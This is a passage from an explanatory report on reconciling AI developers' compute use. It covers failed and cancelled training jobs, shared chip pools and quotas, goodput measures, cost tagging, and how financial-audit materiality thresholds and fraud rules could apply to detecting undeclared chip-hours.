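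Data from larger fleets don't necessarily settle these questions. Wan and colleagues logged about 55,000 incidents across 778,135 training jobs in three months. In 17.3% of the incidents, nothing had broken, and engineers had restarted the job to change its code or data. Converting that share of incidents to a share of chip-hours would require knowing the size of each job. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) uses a larger log from Alibaba, covering a fleet that grew from 111,321 to 155,410 chips. The job identifier is missing from 89% of the records that the study used, which would make it difficult to match a failed attempt with its restart.

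### Cancelled work is often finished work

Konishi and colleagues explain the 73.5% on SAKURAONE as good practice. Researchers don't know in advance how many training steps a model needs, so they set a generous maximum and stop the job when the model no longer improves or the experiment clearly won't succeed. Hu and colleagues observed the same practice on Helios, where users cancelled roughly 70% of jobs on 64 or more chips. Many of these jobs had already produced a satisfactory model.

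The long-document team's sweep shows how arbitrary the label can be. If the team runs it as planned, the log will list 21 jobs totalling 960 chip-hours, all "completed". The team could instead start 16 long jobs, stop 12 of them after 20 chip-hours each and three more after 100 each, and let the best one run to 420. It would use the same 960 chip-hours and learn much the same, but the log would list 15 of the 16 jobs, and 56% of the chip-hours, as cancelled.

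Completed jobs can also use much of their chip time for little gain. Jeon and colleagues could see how the model improved during training for about 2,500 jobs on Philly. Among these, completed jobs used an average of 62% of their chip time on the last 0.1% of improvement, compared with 56% for cancelled ones.

In a reconciliation, the hours used by an approved job that was later cancelled should normally count as declared use. The main exception is a job cancelled because of a breakdown. Konishi and colleagues note that some hardware faults on SAKURAONE led users to cancel their jobs by hand, so the 0.3% for failed jobs leaves out some of the compute lost to these faults.

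### Why the average matters less than the variation

A company that trusts its scheduler log can add up the hours of failed jobs directly. When a job repeats 12 minutes of training, the log records its chips as busy both times, so the repetition doesn't increase the residual. Losses are harder to account for when an inspector doesn't trust the log and instead estimates how much compute the finished model should have needed. On a run like Llama 3's, this inspector would find 1.9 million chip-hours missing.

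But if the inspector knows that such a run loses about 9% of its time, most of the gap disappears. The inspector can subtract a predictable loss of any size, so only unexplained variation around the prediction limits the precision of the reconciliation.

To see how much smaller the variation can be, suppose that the interruptions were independent, and that the run saved a checkpoint every 20 minutes and always took five minutes to restart, so each interruption lost 15 minutes on average. The total use was 21.2 million chip-hours.

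| What the inspector knows about interruptions | Typical error, chip-hours | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so subtracts nothing | 1,900,000 | 9% |
| The expected number and the average loss | 95,000 | 0.45% |
| The actual number and the average loss | 34,000 | 0.16% |
| The time of each stop and of the checkpoint before it, to the nearest 30 seconds | 1,200 | 0.006% |

The typical error in the last three rows is a standard deviation, which a statistical formula for the smallest detectable discrepancy would also use. Even 34,000 chip-hours is a sizeable project and would keep 26 chips busy for the whole 54 days. A record of each stop, however, makes the error from failures almost negligible.

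The second row is optimistic because failure rates don't stay constant. On Meta's larger research cluster, Kokolis and colleagues found that the 30-day average varied from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days. At those rates, a run the size of Llama 3's would have about 280 or 1,940 failures. If each failure lost 15 minutes, the run would lose 1.1 or 7.9 million chip-hours in total. An inspector who used the rate from the wrong month could misjudge the loss by as much as 6.8 million chip-hours.

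Some of these changes have obvious causes. SAKURAONE had 13 faults in its first month of full operation, five in the second and three in the third, which Konishi and colleagues attribute to new equipment settling in. At ByteDance, failures increased when engineers first introduced code for training on long documents. Better detection can also raise the recorded failure rate. Kokolis and colleagues found that adding a new automatic health check tended to increase recorded failures, although the fault had probably been there before.

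Restart times can be even less predictable. In Lablup's study, recovery by hand took a median of 3.3 hours but could take as long as 53, partly because some failures happened at night or at weekends. Leaving 480 chips idle for 53 hours would use up about 25,000 chip-hours, more than twice the unsaved training lost in all 23 abnormal stops combined. On another occasion, operators replaced faulty hardware but didn't renew its software licences, and automatic restarts failed for hours because too few servers could join the job. A dated note in the operators' log would explain a delay like this, which no average could have predicted.

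Llama 3's training speed also varied by 1–2% with the time of day, because hotter air at midday slowed the chips. This variation is larger than the 0.45% in the table, and it affects an inspector's estimate of chip-hours from finished work. But it follows a daily pattern, so the inspector can allow for it as well.

### Which records support a claim of failure

Counting a failure requires confirming that it happened. A completed job leaves a model or results that someone can examine, but a crashed job may leave little, and anything it computed after its last checkpoint is usually gone. This lost work is hard to verify directly, but the time between checkpoints limits its size. With 480 chips and 133.5 minutes between checkpoints, a failure can destroy at most about 1,070 chip-hours of training. At the 45-minute interval given by the Young–Daly formula, the maximum would be 360 chip-hours.

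Checkpoints also leave traces outside the job's own logs. In Lablup's cluster, each save briefly paused the chips and sent about 20 gigabytes per server to storage. The amount the servers wrote matched the amount the storage system received. During a restart, each server read about 200 gigabytes over about 25 minutes. An auditor could therefore use the storage system's records to check a claim that a job crashed and restarted.

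Nvidia's driver, the software that connects the operating system to the chip, also writes a numbered code when it detects a fault. Code 79 means the server has lost contact with a chip, and code 94 indicates a memory error. But Lablup had driver codes for only 10 of the 21 individual server failures it identified. In most of the others, the cause was unknown, the server had slowed down, or the hardware had failed without producing a code.

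An error message may also point to the wrong cause. If one chip waits too long for another, the log may record a network error when the second chip was actually stuck loading data. Wan and colleagues traced 62 cases of one type of memory error in large jobs and found that faulty user code caused 41 and infrastructure caused 21. To help separate the two, Kokolis and colleagues at Meta attribute a failed job to hardware if a health check detected a serious fault in the job's last ten minutes or the five minutes after it ended. Fewer than 1% of successful jobs have a failed check, so a failed check should rarely coincide with an unrelated job failure.

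The label "failed" is weaker evidence by itself, because it depends on an error code from the user's own program, whereas driver codes, storage records and repair tickets come from systems that an ordinary user doesn't normally control. Restart logs also help, particularly when software does the restarting. In Lablup's study, half of the automatic retries began 10 to 11 minutes after the previous attempt ended, while manual restarts came 0 to 430 minutes after. Attempts are much easier to match if the job keeps its number, as it does at Meta when the system requeues it after a failed health check.

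Some failures will remain unexplained, but on Philly these used little chip time. Jeon and colleagues wrote more than 230 rules for recognising the cause of a failure from a job's output. The rules could not identify a cause for 4.2% of failures, which used only 0.21% of the chip time taken by all failures, or about 1,700 chip-hours in 75 days. For the eight most frequent causes, each affected user had the same kind of failure 39 times on average, and one engineer submitted a series of jobs that all ran out of memory. A long run of similar crashes under one person's name is therefore not suspicious in itself, and an auditor would need to check the driver and storage records before drawing any conclusion.

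## How do shared pools obscure who used which chips?

A scheduler log shows who submitted a job, even if the job crashed. It may not show whose budget the job's chips came from, because teams often share a pool of chips under quotas or priorities. Pooling keeps expensive chips busy, but it can make a team's budget a poor guide to what the team ran.

### Why developers pool chips

Runway, which trains video-generation models, had teams whose need for chips rose and fell at different times. *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) gives an example in which three teams have 80, 40 and 32 chips reserved but use only 64, 24 and 0. If each team keeps its chips to itself, 42% of the chips sit idle. If any team can take any chip, no team can count on having enough for an important training run. Runway now guarantees each team its reserved chips but lends idle ones to a common queue. Kafonek and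 Dorsey report that this raised GPU utilisation, which here seems to mean the share of chips in use, by more than 20 percentage points.

How much a developer gains from sharing chips depends on how differently its teams behave. *GFS* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines a cluster of 10,365 chips at the Chinese company Alibaba. One organisation using the cluster needed between 74 and 86 chips over time, and another needed between 67 and 90. With separate chips, they would need 176 to cover both peaks. If they shared, they would need at least 164, a saving of at most 12 chips. Research teams' use can vary far more, as it did at Runway, where the third team used no chips.

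Fixed quotas can also make jobs wait while chips are idle. *DeepShare* (2026) describes a 219-chip university cluster split into 12 groups with monthly quotas. Groups used up their quotas in bursts, and further jobs had to queue even though the chips' average compute use over the week was only 19.8%.

Some companies pool chips across business units. Alibaba set up a unit in March 2026 that centralises its fragmented computing resources, according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2026).

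### Quotas, loans and gaps

Runway manages its pool with Kueue, an open-source program that controls when a job may start. According to Kueue's *Cluster Queue* documentation, each team's queue has a quota, and queues in the same group can borrow each other's unused quota. Administrators can cap how much a queue borrows or lends. *Queue-Theoretic Admission Control for Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters* (2026) describes this design as representative of Slurm and of cloud companies' own schedulers.

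A loan lasts until the owner wants the chips back. Kueue then looks for jobs to stop, starting with those in queues that are borrowing, then those with the lowest priority, then the most recently started. *ModelLess* (2026) explains that Google's cluster manager, Borg, also mixes priority tiers, running customer-facing services and less urgent batch work on the same machines and stopping the batch work when it needs room.

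Backfilling uses gaps in the schedule. Suppose a job needs 2,000 chips, but only 1,000 are free and the rest will be busy for another six hours. The scheduler can run smaller jobs on the free chips if they will finish within six hours. This requires good estimates of how long jobs take, which users seldom give. In *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, only about 20% of requested durations were within a factor of two of the actual time. Kueue's default rule is looser and lets newer jobs that fit go ahead of older ones that don't.

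After a few days of borrowing and backfilling, the chips on which a job ran reveal little about who was entitled to them.

### Three teams, one pool

Suppose the imaginary developer has grown to 3,000 chips. Its long-document, video and code teams each have a quota of 1,000 chips for 100 hours, or 100,000 chip-hours. The video team is waiting for a dataset and runs nothing, so the code team borrows most of the video team's chips.

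| Team | Quota | Jobs under the team's name | Use charged to the team's quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-document | 100,000 | 96,000 | 96,000 |
| Video | 100,000 | 0 | 84,000 |
| Code | 100,000 | 184,000 | 100,000 |
| Total | 300,000 | 280,000 | 280,000 |

Servers under repair account for 8,000 chip-hours and measured idle time for 9,000, so the identity for the pool is:

300,000 = 280,000 + 8,000 + 9,000 + 3,000

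The residual is 1% of capacity. Yet according to the names on the jobs, the code team is 84% over budget and the video team has used nothing. According to the quota charges, the code team is exactly on budget and the video team has used 84% of its share, although it ran no jobs. Both records are correct and have the same total, so the pool obscures whose budget covered the work but not how much work was done.

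A long accounting period can hide borrowing altogether. If the code team used no chips for 50 hours and 2,000 for the next 50, its total would match its budget of 100,000 chip-hours exactly, even though half of its work ran on borrowed chips.

Undeclared work would still raise the residual, but lending makes misdeclared work harder to notice. If somebody recorded 5,000 chip-hours of private work as a code-team job, the team would go from 84% over budget to 89% over, and few managers would notice. With fixed partitions, the code team could not have used more than 100,000 chip-hours.

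A dated record of each loan, including its lender and borrower, would restore much of the lost information. Kueue already has to count loans to reclaim them, so the developer would mostly need to save the data.

The loan record wouldn't fully settle who used which chips. Kafonek and Dorsey say that a team may wait 20 to 30 minutes between reclaiming its chips and starting its job, because the borrower's job has to shut down first. If the video team reclaimed 1,000 chips and the handover took 25 minutes, about 420 chip-hours would be hard to assign to either team. Cutting a team's quota also doesn't stop the jobs it is already running, so a team can exceed its new limit without breaking any rule.

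Quotas record permission to use chips, so they can also differ from the hardware that exists. At Runway, the list of quotas and the list of physical servers are separate files, and an automatic check blocks any change that would promise more chips than exist. When the two lists don't match, Kueue can approve a job for which no chips are free, and an auditor who counted approved time as use would overstate use. Kafonek and Dorsey also mention debugging programs and system components that use chips but that Kueue doesn't track. Unless another log records their chip time, it ends up in the residual.

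### Reserved, occupied and productive chips

People can mean at least three things when they call a cluster "full". A *reserved* chip is one a team is entitled to use. An *occupied* chip has a job assigned to it. A *productively used* chip is doing work that someone will keep. The video team's 1,000 chips were reserved throughout, whether or not anyone borrowed them.

Google has published a way to measure the last of these. Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, define ML Productivity Goodput for Google's own AI chips, called TPUs:

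ML Productivity Goodput = scheduling goodput × runtime goodput × program goodput

Scheduling goodput is the share of the fleet's chip time in which jobs have all the chips they need at once. A job that needs 1,000 chips and has 900 can't make progress, so its time doesn't count. Runtime goodput is the share of that time in which jobs make progress and save it in a checkpoint. It excludes start-up, waiting for data and work lost in a crash. Program goodput, which is close to utilisation, is the time a job's calculations would take at the chips' theoretical peak divided by the time they took.

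For the 3,000-chip pool, with invented percentages, the calculation could be:

| Chip-hours | What they represent | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | Capacity | |
| 270,000 | Jobs had all their chips | Scheduling goodput 90% |
| 243,000 | Jobs made progress and saved it | Runtime goodput 90% |
| 121,500 | Time the same work would take at peak speed | Program goodput 50% |

ML Productivity Goodput is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 40.5%, although jobs occupied 93% of the pool. Jobs in the log account for most of the 178,500 chip-hours between the top and bottom rows, because they waited, restarted or ran below peak speed. An auditor who mistook low productivity for undeclared work would be looking for a workload 60 times larger than the residual.

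Wongpanich and colleagues report scheduling goodput above 95% for jobs of every size but give no total for the fleet. These percentages are presumably shares of the time assigned to jobs of each size, so they don't show how many chips were empty. If they were shares of all Google's chips, they would add up to well over 100%.

### How a full cluster can have room to spare

Chips can sit idle even when people are queueing for them. If each of 125 eight-chip servers is running a one-chip job, 875 chips are free, but a job that needs all eight chips in one server can't start. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* summarises *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale*, a study of this problem at Alibaba by Li, Yang and colleagues (2026). Whole chips sat idle there because they were scattered across servers, lacked suitable ordinary processors beside them, were in the wrong part of the network,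 or belonged to users who had reserved too many.

Duan and colleagues found that Alibaba's A100s, an older Nvidia chip, were assigned to jobs 74% of the time, and its A800s 63% of the time. The cluster had more than 400 servers with eight A100s each, so on average more than 820 A100s had no job. Operators may deliberately leave machines underused so that urgent jobs can start quickly, according to Wongpanich and colleagues.

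Even after a job is assigned chips, it may never start. In Alibaba's log, 52.7% of 40 million job records describe jobs that were given a suitable server but never became ready to run. This percentage counts records rather than chip-hours, and the jobs differ greatly in size and length. In a sample of about two million records, 91.6% of training jobs became ready, compared with 42.4% of offline inference jobs, which process data in bulk without a user waiting. The share of jobs that never start may therefore be much lower than 52.7% for a developer's large training runs.

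*Plenty of Room in the Middle* measured how fully running jobs used the 319 chips in a university cluster. Each chip contains 108 small processing units, whose activity was sampled every tenth of a second for ten days in autumn 2024, although the study appeared only in October 2026. Half the jobs kept less than 5% of the units busy on average. Yet the median single-chip job waited almost two hours to start, and the median multi-chip job waited two days.

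The researchers used a finer measure than Nvidia's standard monitoring tool, which reports how often a chip is doing anything at all. With the standard tool, a job that continuously uses only one of the chip's 108 units can make the whole chip appear 100% busy.

However, half the jobs do not necessarily account for half the chip time. About 14% of jobs lasted under a minute and never used their chip, but together they held only 0.02% of the reserved time. Average use of the processing units across the cluster was 29%.

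A university only partly resembles an AI developer. Chemists and chemical engineers reserved about 61% of the chip time and computer scientists 5%, and 95% of jobs requested a single chip. On Alibaba's cluster, about 70% of the units into which jobs are divided requested all eight chips in a server. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) notes that academic clusters have a broader mix of short jobs, debugging and interactive sessions than many commercial ones. A developer's researchers also run short jobs, debug code and work interactively, so the university's figures may be a rough guide to small experiments, but they are a bad guide to a training run on thousands of chips, where engineers have strong reason to remove waste.

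Low use of this kind doesn't add to the residual, because the log still counts the chips as occupied.

### Pools that cross company boundaries

Companies also pool chips with each other, so even a developer's total depends on whether its cloud partners' chips are counted. Epoch AI puts this ambiguity at around 10–25% for OpenAI and Anthropic, which could mean hundreds of thousands of chips. By its estimates, OpenAI's own fleet was 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Microsoft's chips running OpenAI models might have amounted to a quarter of that, or 435,000.

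Some AI developers share chips with the rest of a larger company. Google DeepMind shares Google's with advertising, search and a cloud business that rents chips to outsiders. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to the cloud business in 2025, but that half includes much of the work of running DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. Using evidence like this, Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind has 32–67% of Google's working AI chips. Epoch's central estimate for Google as a whole is 3.42 million H100-equivalents, so that range spans 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

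Meta's AI lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs, is hard to separate from the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. Epoch AI uses a rough range of 33–80% for the lab's share, by its own account. It also says there is no clear line between DeepMind's frontier work and Google's core business, so better data alone might not settle the matter.

These ranges describe what outsiders know. Google's own staff can presumably see which accounts used which chips, though they would still have to decide whether a model that improves both Gemini and search counts as DeepMind's work. Any reconciliation would need to set such rules before counting, because if the people doing it could move chips in or out of DeepMind's fleet afterwards, they could make almost any discrepancy disappear.

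Chips can also pass from one developer to another. SpaceX, which owns the developer SpaceXAI, agreed in May 2026 to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates the site's capacity at about 280,000 H100-equivalents. If SpaceX and Anthropic recorded the handover one day apart, 6.7 million H100-equivalent hours could appear in both companies' accounts or in neither.

### Tags and internal bills

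Companies already have ways to divide the cost of shared computers, usually by tagging each job or server with a team, project or purpose. The finance department adds up the cost for each tag and either shows the team the total or deducts it from the team's budget. This gives teams a reason to give back idle chips they are paying for and to complain if they are billed for someone else's job.

Most published figures on how well this works are targets. The FinOps Foundation, a body for people who manage cloud spending, says that a company at its middle level of maturity should allocate at least 80% of its cloud costs to a part of the company, and one at the top level 90%. Another of its guides sets the middle target at 85% of costs assigned to a known owner. A company could meet the top target with a tenth of its spending unallocated. The Foundation accepts that complete consistency may be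 difficult, partly because companies change their tagging rules over time.

A small labeling omission can leave most of a bill without an owner. *Who Pays for the KV Cache?* (Urista, 2026) uses a month of invented bills for a company whose models each ran across several servers. The software that starts each model uses one template for the leading server and another for the rest. When only the leader's template carried the team's tag, 66% of the bill had no owner. A fallback rule that used any available label cut this to 4%, but it assigned 61% of the bill to "vllm", which is a program rather than a team. Because the bills are invented, they illustrate how attribution can fail but don't measure how often it does.

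Tags can't show how to divide a chip's time among teams that use it at the same moment. An inference server typically handles requests from many users together, and there is more than one reasonable way to divide its time. Urista tested this on one H100 with simulated traffic from four teams. Charging by the amount of text processed gave a search team 12 to 14 percentage points more of the bill than dividing the time equally among the requests in progress. Urista regards neither method as the true answer. Over 1,000 chip-hours, the choice between them would change the search team's share by 120 to 140 chip-hours without changing the total.

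Some small shared services have no record of who used them. *Carbon accounting in the Cloud* (2024), which divides a data centre's emissions among its users, allocates the energy of each such service in proportion to what users paid for the service. When all the users are internal, this leaves nothing unallocated, so attributing 100% of the energy doesn't show that anyone measured who used what. A compute report that divided unexplained chip-hours among teams in the same way would have no residual, and so would be useless for finding undeclared work.

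Combining separate billing records can also make the total wrong. In another of Urista's constructed cases, a company added the bills from its model suppliers to the log of the internal gateway through which staff used the suppliers' models. The combined total of $57,813 counted $11,815 twice.

A developer also has to decide how to treat logged jobs that have no owner. If 10% of the pool's 280,000 logged chip-hours had no usable tag, nobody could match those 28,000 to an approved project. The residual would stay at 3,000 chip-hours if the developer counted them as declared because they were logged, but would rise to 31,000 if declared use required an owner. The stricter rule is better for finding undeclared work, but only if someone fixes the tags first. This may take less effort than it sounds, since correcting the three most expensive omissions in Urista's example reduced the unowned share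 from 66.9% to 1.9%.

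## What is a materiality threshold, and does it carry over from money to compute?

The imaginary 3,000-chip pool had a residual of 3,000 chip-hours, or 31,000 if every logged job needs an owner. Someone has to decide whether either figure is large enough to investigate. Financial auditors often make similar decisions, because a large company's accounts nearly always contain some errors. They set a materiality threshold, the size above which they judge an error matters to people who rely on the accounts.

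### How auditors define it

Many countries use auditing standards from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Its *International Standard on Auditing 320* (2010) treats an error or omission as material if one could reasonably expect it, alone or together with other errors, to influence the economic decisions that people make from the accounts. The auditor considers the needs that readers of the accounts share, not those particular to one shareholder, and may assume that readers know something about business.

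In the US, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly altered the "total mix" of information. *AS 2105* (2010), a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees public company auditors, takes this definition from the Supreme Court.

Before checking anything, the auditor turns this idea into an amount of money, called *overall materiality*, which helps determine how much to check. The auditor also sets a lower working figure, *performance materiality*, because an audit that looked only for single errors above the overall figure could miss many smaller ones that together exceed it. The gap between the two figures leaves room for undetected errors. The PCAOB uses a similar term, "tolerable misstatement", for the limits for particular accounts and business units.

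Auditors needn't list errors that are *clearly trivial*, a stricter description than "not material". According to the Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450 (Revised June 2016)* (2025), the British version of an international standard, these errors are of a wholly different order of magnitude or nature from material ones, and inconsequential even when added together. An auditor who is unsure whether an error is clearly trivial keeps it on the list.

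### A $100 million profit

Suppose a manufacturer expects a profit of $100 million before tax. Its auditor sets overall materiality at 5% of this, or $5 million, and performance materiality at $3.5 million. The auditor also decides that errors below $250,000 are clearly trivial, and then finds four errors above that amount.

| Error | Overstates profit by | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The company recorded some of next year's sales this year | $1.8 million | Factual |
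| It left out several suppliers' bills | $1.5 million | Factual |
| It overvalued its stock, judging by a sample | $1.2 million | Projected |
| It assumed its machines would last unreasonably long | $0.9 million | Judgmental |

The Financial Reporting Council distinguishes between factual, judgmental and projected errors. A factual error is one about which there is no doubt. A judgmental error is a disagreement with the managers' estimates or choice of accounting method. A projected error is the auditor's estimate of the error in a whole population, based on a sample.

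Each error is well below $3.5 million, but together they overstate profit by $5.4 million, which is material. The auditor asks the managers to correct all four. If they correct only the last one, $4.5 million remains, which is below the threshold. But a few undetected errors could push the total over it, so the auditor must consider whether to do more work.

The threshold can also change. If the year's profit turns out to be $80 million, 5% is only $4 million, and the uncorrected $4.5 million is material after all.

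Errors in opposite directions don't necessarily cancel. If the company had overstated both its sales and its expenses by $6 million, its profit would be right, but anyone who used the sales figure would still be misled.

### Where the 5% comes from

The 5% figure is a custom. The IAASB gives it only as an example of what an auditor might choose for a profit-making manufacturer, alongside 1% of revenue or expenses for a non-profit, and says that higher or lower percentages may be appropriate. CPA Ireland's *Materiality and its Practicalities* lists common ranges, including 0.5–1% of revenue, 1–2% of total assets and 5–10% of profit after tax, and advises using the lower percentages when the risk is high. The choice of base can matter more than the percentage. If the manufacturer had revenue of $2 billion, the revenue range would give a threshold of $10–20 million instead of $5 million.

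In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accept 5% as a first step but write that relying on it exclusively "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". The bulletin gives the staff's interpretation and isn't a rule. The international standard may change, since the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules a revision to start in 2027.

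### Choosing a base for compute

An ordinary financial audit cannot replace a compute threshold. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.945 billion. Even if that had been its only expense, a materiality threshold of 1% of expenses would have been $89 million, enough to rent about 45 million H100-hours at $2 each. That is more than twice what Meta's main Llama 3 run used. An employee who misuses rented chips may also cause no error in the accounts, because the company owes the same rent whatever the chips are used for.

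A developer that sets its own threshold can base it on any of several totals. In the 3,000-chip pool, 1% of metered capacity is 3,000 chip-hours, so the residual is exactly at the threshold. But 1% of logged use is 2,800 chip-hours, which the residual exceeds. Capacity is the better base because it is independent of the log the reconciliation tests.

A percentage threshold is hard to apply to a fast-growing fleet because the amount of compute it represents grows too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. One percent of that fleet's annual capacity is 152 million chip-hours, or seven times the Llama 3 run. At 40% utilisation, that would provide about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the level at which the revoked US executive order required a report. Because OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled during 2025, the threshold would have roughly tripled as well.

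Percentage thresholds suit investors because a $5 million error matters less when valuing a large company than a small one. But a model doesn't become less dangerous because its developer has bought more chips. For safety, a threshold set at a fixed number of chip-hours or FLOP makes more sense, and the developer could lower it as researchers learn to do more with the same compute.

The accounting period also matters. Suppose the pool has 2,000 chip-hours of undeclared work in every 100-hour period, against a threshold of 3,000. No single period exceeds the threshold, but after ten periods the total is 20,000. For this reason, financial auditors also consider uncorrected errors from earlier years, and a developer could similarly keep a running total.

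### Whose decisions does the threshold serve?

Investors mostly want to know what a company is worth, so auditors can treat them as a group. People who would rely on a compute reconciliation have more varied concerns. A finance director would care little about 3,000 chip-hours, which cost about $6,000 to rent. A research director may care only whether one team is crowding out another. A board that worries about misuse of an unreleased model may want to know about far smaller amounts, while a regulator may apply a legal limit in FLOP that is far larger.

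No single threshold can suit them all, but the financial standards offer a partial solution. If smaller errors in an account would influence readers, the auditor sets a lower threshold for that account. The IAASB gives managers' pay as an example, and the PCAOB mentions deals involving a conflict of interest. A developer could likewise set a threshold of 3,000 chip-hours for ordinary research and 100 for any work that involves an unreleased model or someone who can edit the scheduler log.

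The lower threshold is harder to apply to compute than to managers' pay. A financial auditor knows which account to examine, but the residual consists of chip-hours nobody has identified. An auditor therefore can't tell whether 100 of them involved an unreleased model. The developer would first have to confine such models to particular servers and reconcile those servers separately.

### Dividing the threshold among teams

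The PCAOB requires auditors to set each business unit's limit below the threshold for the whole company, and low enough that the errors left across all units are unlikely to add up to a material amount. It doesn't prescribe a formula for setting these limits.

Suppose the pool has an overall threshold of 3,000 chip-hours and a working threshold of 2,100, which leaves 900 for anything the checks miss. Dividing the 2,100 equally gives the long-document, video and code teams 700 each. If errors were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, they would partly cancel, and the typical total error for three teams would be only √3 times that for one, so each team could have a limit of about 1,200. That limit is reasonable for errors from faulty meters, but undeclared work only ever adds to the residual, so 700 is safer.

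Dividing the threshold by team works for comparing planned with actual use, where every job is labeled with a team, but not for the residual, because undeclared work has no team. If the chips were in three separately metered halls, the developer could divide the threshold by hall instead and at least learn where the unexplained work ran.

A developer also needs a clearly trivial level for single jobs, but ignoring every unlabelled job below that level could miss a large total. If the level were 100 chip-hours, for example, the developer would ignore 40 test jobs of 80 chip-hours each, which together use 3,200 chip-hours, more than the overall threshold. AI agents that submit jobs overnight could easily produce that many. It would be better for software to list every unlabelled job and for people to review only the larger ones and the total.

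The rule against cancelling errors carries over directly. If the developer counted 3,000 idle chip-hours twice, the residual would fall by 3,000, which could hide the same amount of unlabelled work. An auditor should record both errors, even though the residual is the same as if neither had happened.

### Small jobs can matter more than large ones

The analogy holds up fairly well so far, but it assumes that importance grows with size. This is usually true of financial errors, since an investor has more reason to care about a $10 million error than a $1 million one.

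Compute is different because a small workload can matter more than a large one. Suppose a team wastes 20,000 chip-hours on an experiment with a mistake in its data. The company loses about $40,000 and some of the team's time. An employee then uses 320 chip-hours, less than a sixtieth as much, to fine-tune an unreleased model, which means training it a little further on a small dataset to change its behaviour. If this removes the model's guardrails, it matters much more than the wasted experiment. A threshold of 3,000 chip-hours would flag the experiment and miss the fine-tuning.

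Auditors do not judge errors by size alone. A single $300,000 error could turn a $100,000 loss into a reported profit of $200,000, and most investors would consider that material. The SEC and the Financial Reporting Council both list circumstances that can make a small error material, and many of these have a counterpart in compute.

| What can make a small financial error material | A compute counterpart |
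|---|---|
| It affects whether the company complies with regulations | The work takes a model over a legal compute threshold |
| It involves members of the management | The work belongs to someone who approves budgets |
| It concerns a part of the business that is important to its future | The work uses an unreleased model |
| It masks a change in a trend | Mislabelled jobs hide a fall in a safety team's share of compute |
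| It conceals an unlawful transaction | The work has a purpose that the law forbids |

The SEC's staff wrote their bulletin about errors in financial statements. According to the text in the Federal Register (1999), it isn't meant as definitive guidance on materiality in other contexts, such as judging an auditor's independence. A compute auditor can therefore draw questions from it but can't cite it as authority for the answers.

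### Fraud has stricter rules than error

Auditors treat deliberate misstatements differently from accidental ones. The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, distinguishes fraud from error by whether the underlying act was intentional. Fraud by senior management is ordinarily material however little money it involves, partly because it casts doubt on the people responsible for the company's controls. The IAASB's summary of the changes, *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), explains that auditors must look into every instance of fraud or suspected fraud before they can set any aside as "clearly inconsequential".

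American law also requires public companies to keep books that reflect their transactions accurately and in reasonable detail, regardless of materiality. The SEC's staff say "reasonable" means detailed enough to satisfy prudent officials managing their own affairs. A company needn't spend heavily to correct tiny errors, but it has little excuse for leaving one it could correct cheaply.

This may be the most useful idea for compute. A prudent official would probably require every job, whatever its size, to have an owner and a stated purpose, and would use the materiality threshold only to decide which unexplained totals to investigate. The 320 chip-hour fine-tuning job would then break a rule even though it is far too small to be material by size.

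These rules answer the complaint that materiality ignores small but serious acts, but they don't help much with finding such acts. The IAASB concedes that auditors can't practicably design checks for errors that are material only because of their nature, and the PCAOB says much the same. Once an auditor knows about the fine-tuning job, its nature makes it material, but until then it is 320 unexplained chip-hours among 3,000, with nothing to distinguish it from the rest.

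The IAASB warns that an auditor is less likely to discover a material fraud than a material error, because the people responsible may forge records or work together. Auditors are even more likely to miss fraud by managers, who can often override the controls that would stop an ordinary employee. The IAASB also notes that checks that work well for detecting errors may not work for fraud.

Correcting the record also achieves less for compute than for money. If an accountant corrects an error before the company publishes its accounts, readers never rely on the wrong figure. But a developer can add a missing job to its log only after the job has run.

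### What matters and what can be seen

A materiality threshold reflects how large a discrepancy must be for people to care about it. Lowering it does not lower the detection threshold, which depends on how precise the records are. If the pool's residual normally varies between 1,000 and 7,000 chip-hours, an undeclared job of 3,000 could easily pass for ordinary variation, even if the board has declared that 3,000 is material.

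Financial auditors who set a lower materiality figure can narrow this gap by examining more invoices or writing to more customers, because the evidence usually exists. A compute auditor can also examine more log entries, but can't recover a power reading that no meter took. The developer must therefore choose its threshold before the period begins, while it can still install the meters.

A large residual may be worth investigating even when nobody suspects a large secret job. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company that can't account for its own compute may not fully understand its own activities, or may be trying to mislead its auditors.

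The reverse case is less worrying. Software might find a mislabelled job of 5 chip-hours easily, and the developer could correct the label.

### How much confidence can an auditor offer?

What auditors can conclude depends on how much they check as well as on the threshold. Financial auditors distinguish between reasonable assurance, which the IAASB describes as high but not absolute, and limited assurance, which is weaker and requires less work. Under limited assurance, the auditor typically reports only that nothing came to light to suggest a material problem.

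Brundage and colleagues extend this idea to AI developers. They propose independent audits of a company's safety and security, with four AI Assurance Levels. The table gives the parts that concern compute, with their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Evidence about compute | Undisclosed work it could detect | When it might be ready | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Mostly the company's own statements | None | Already | $300,000–600,000 |
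| 2, moderate | Compute allocation records and samples of training logs | None reliably | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Detailed logs and compute accounting, with cryptographic evidence of where the records came from | Major training runs | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | Relatively small training runs and inference jobs | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

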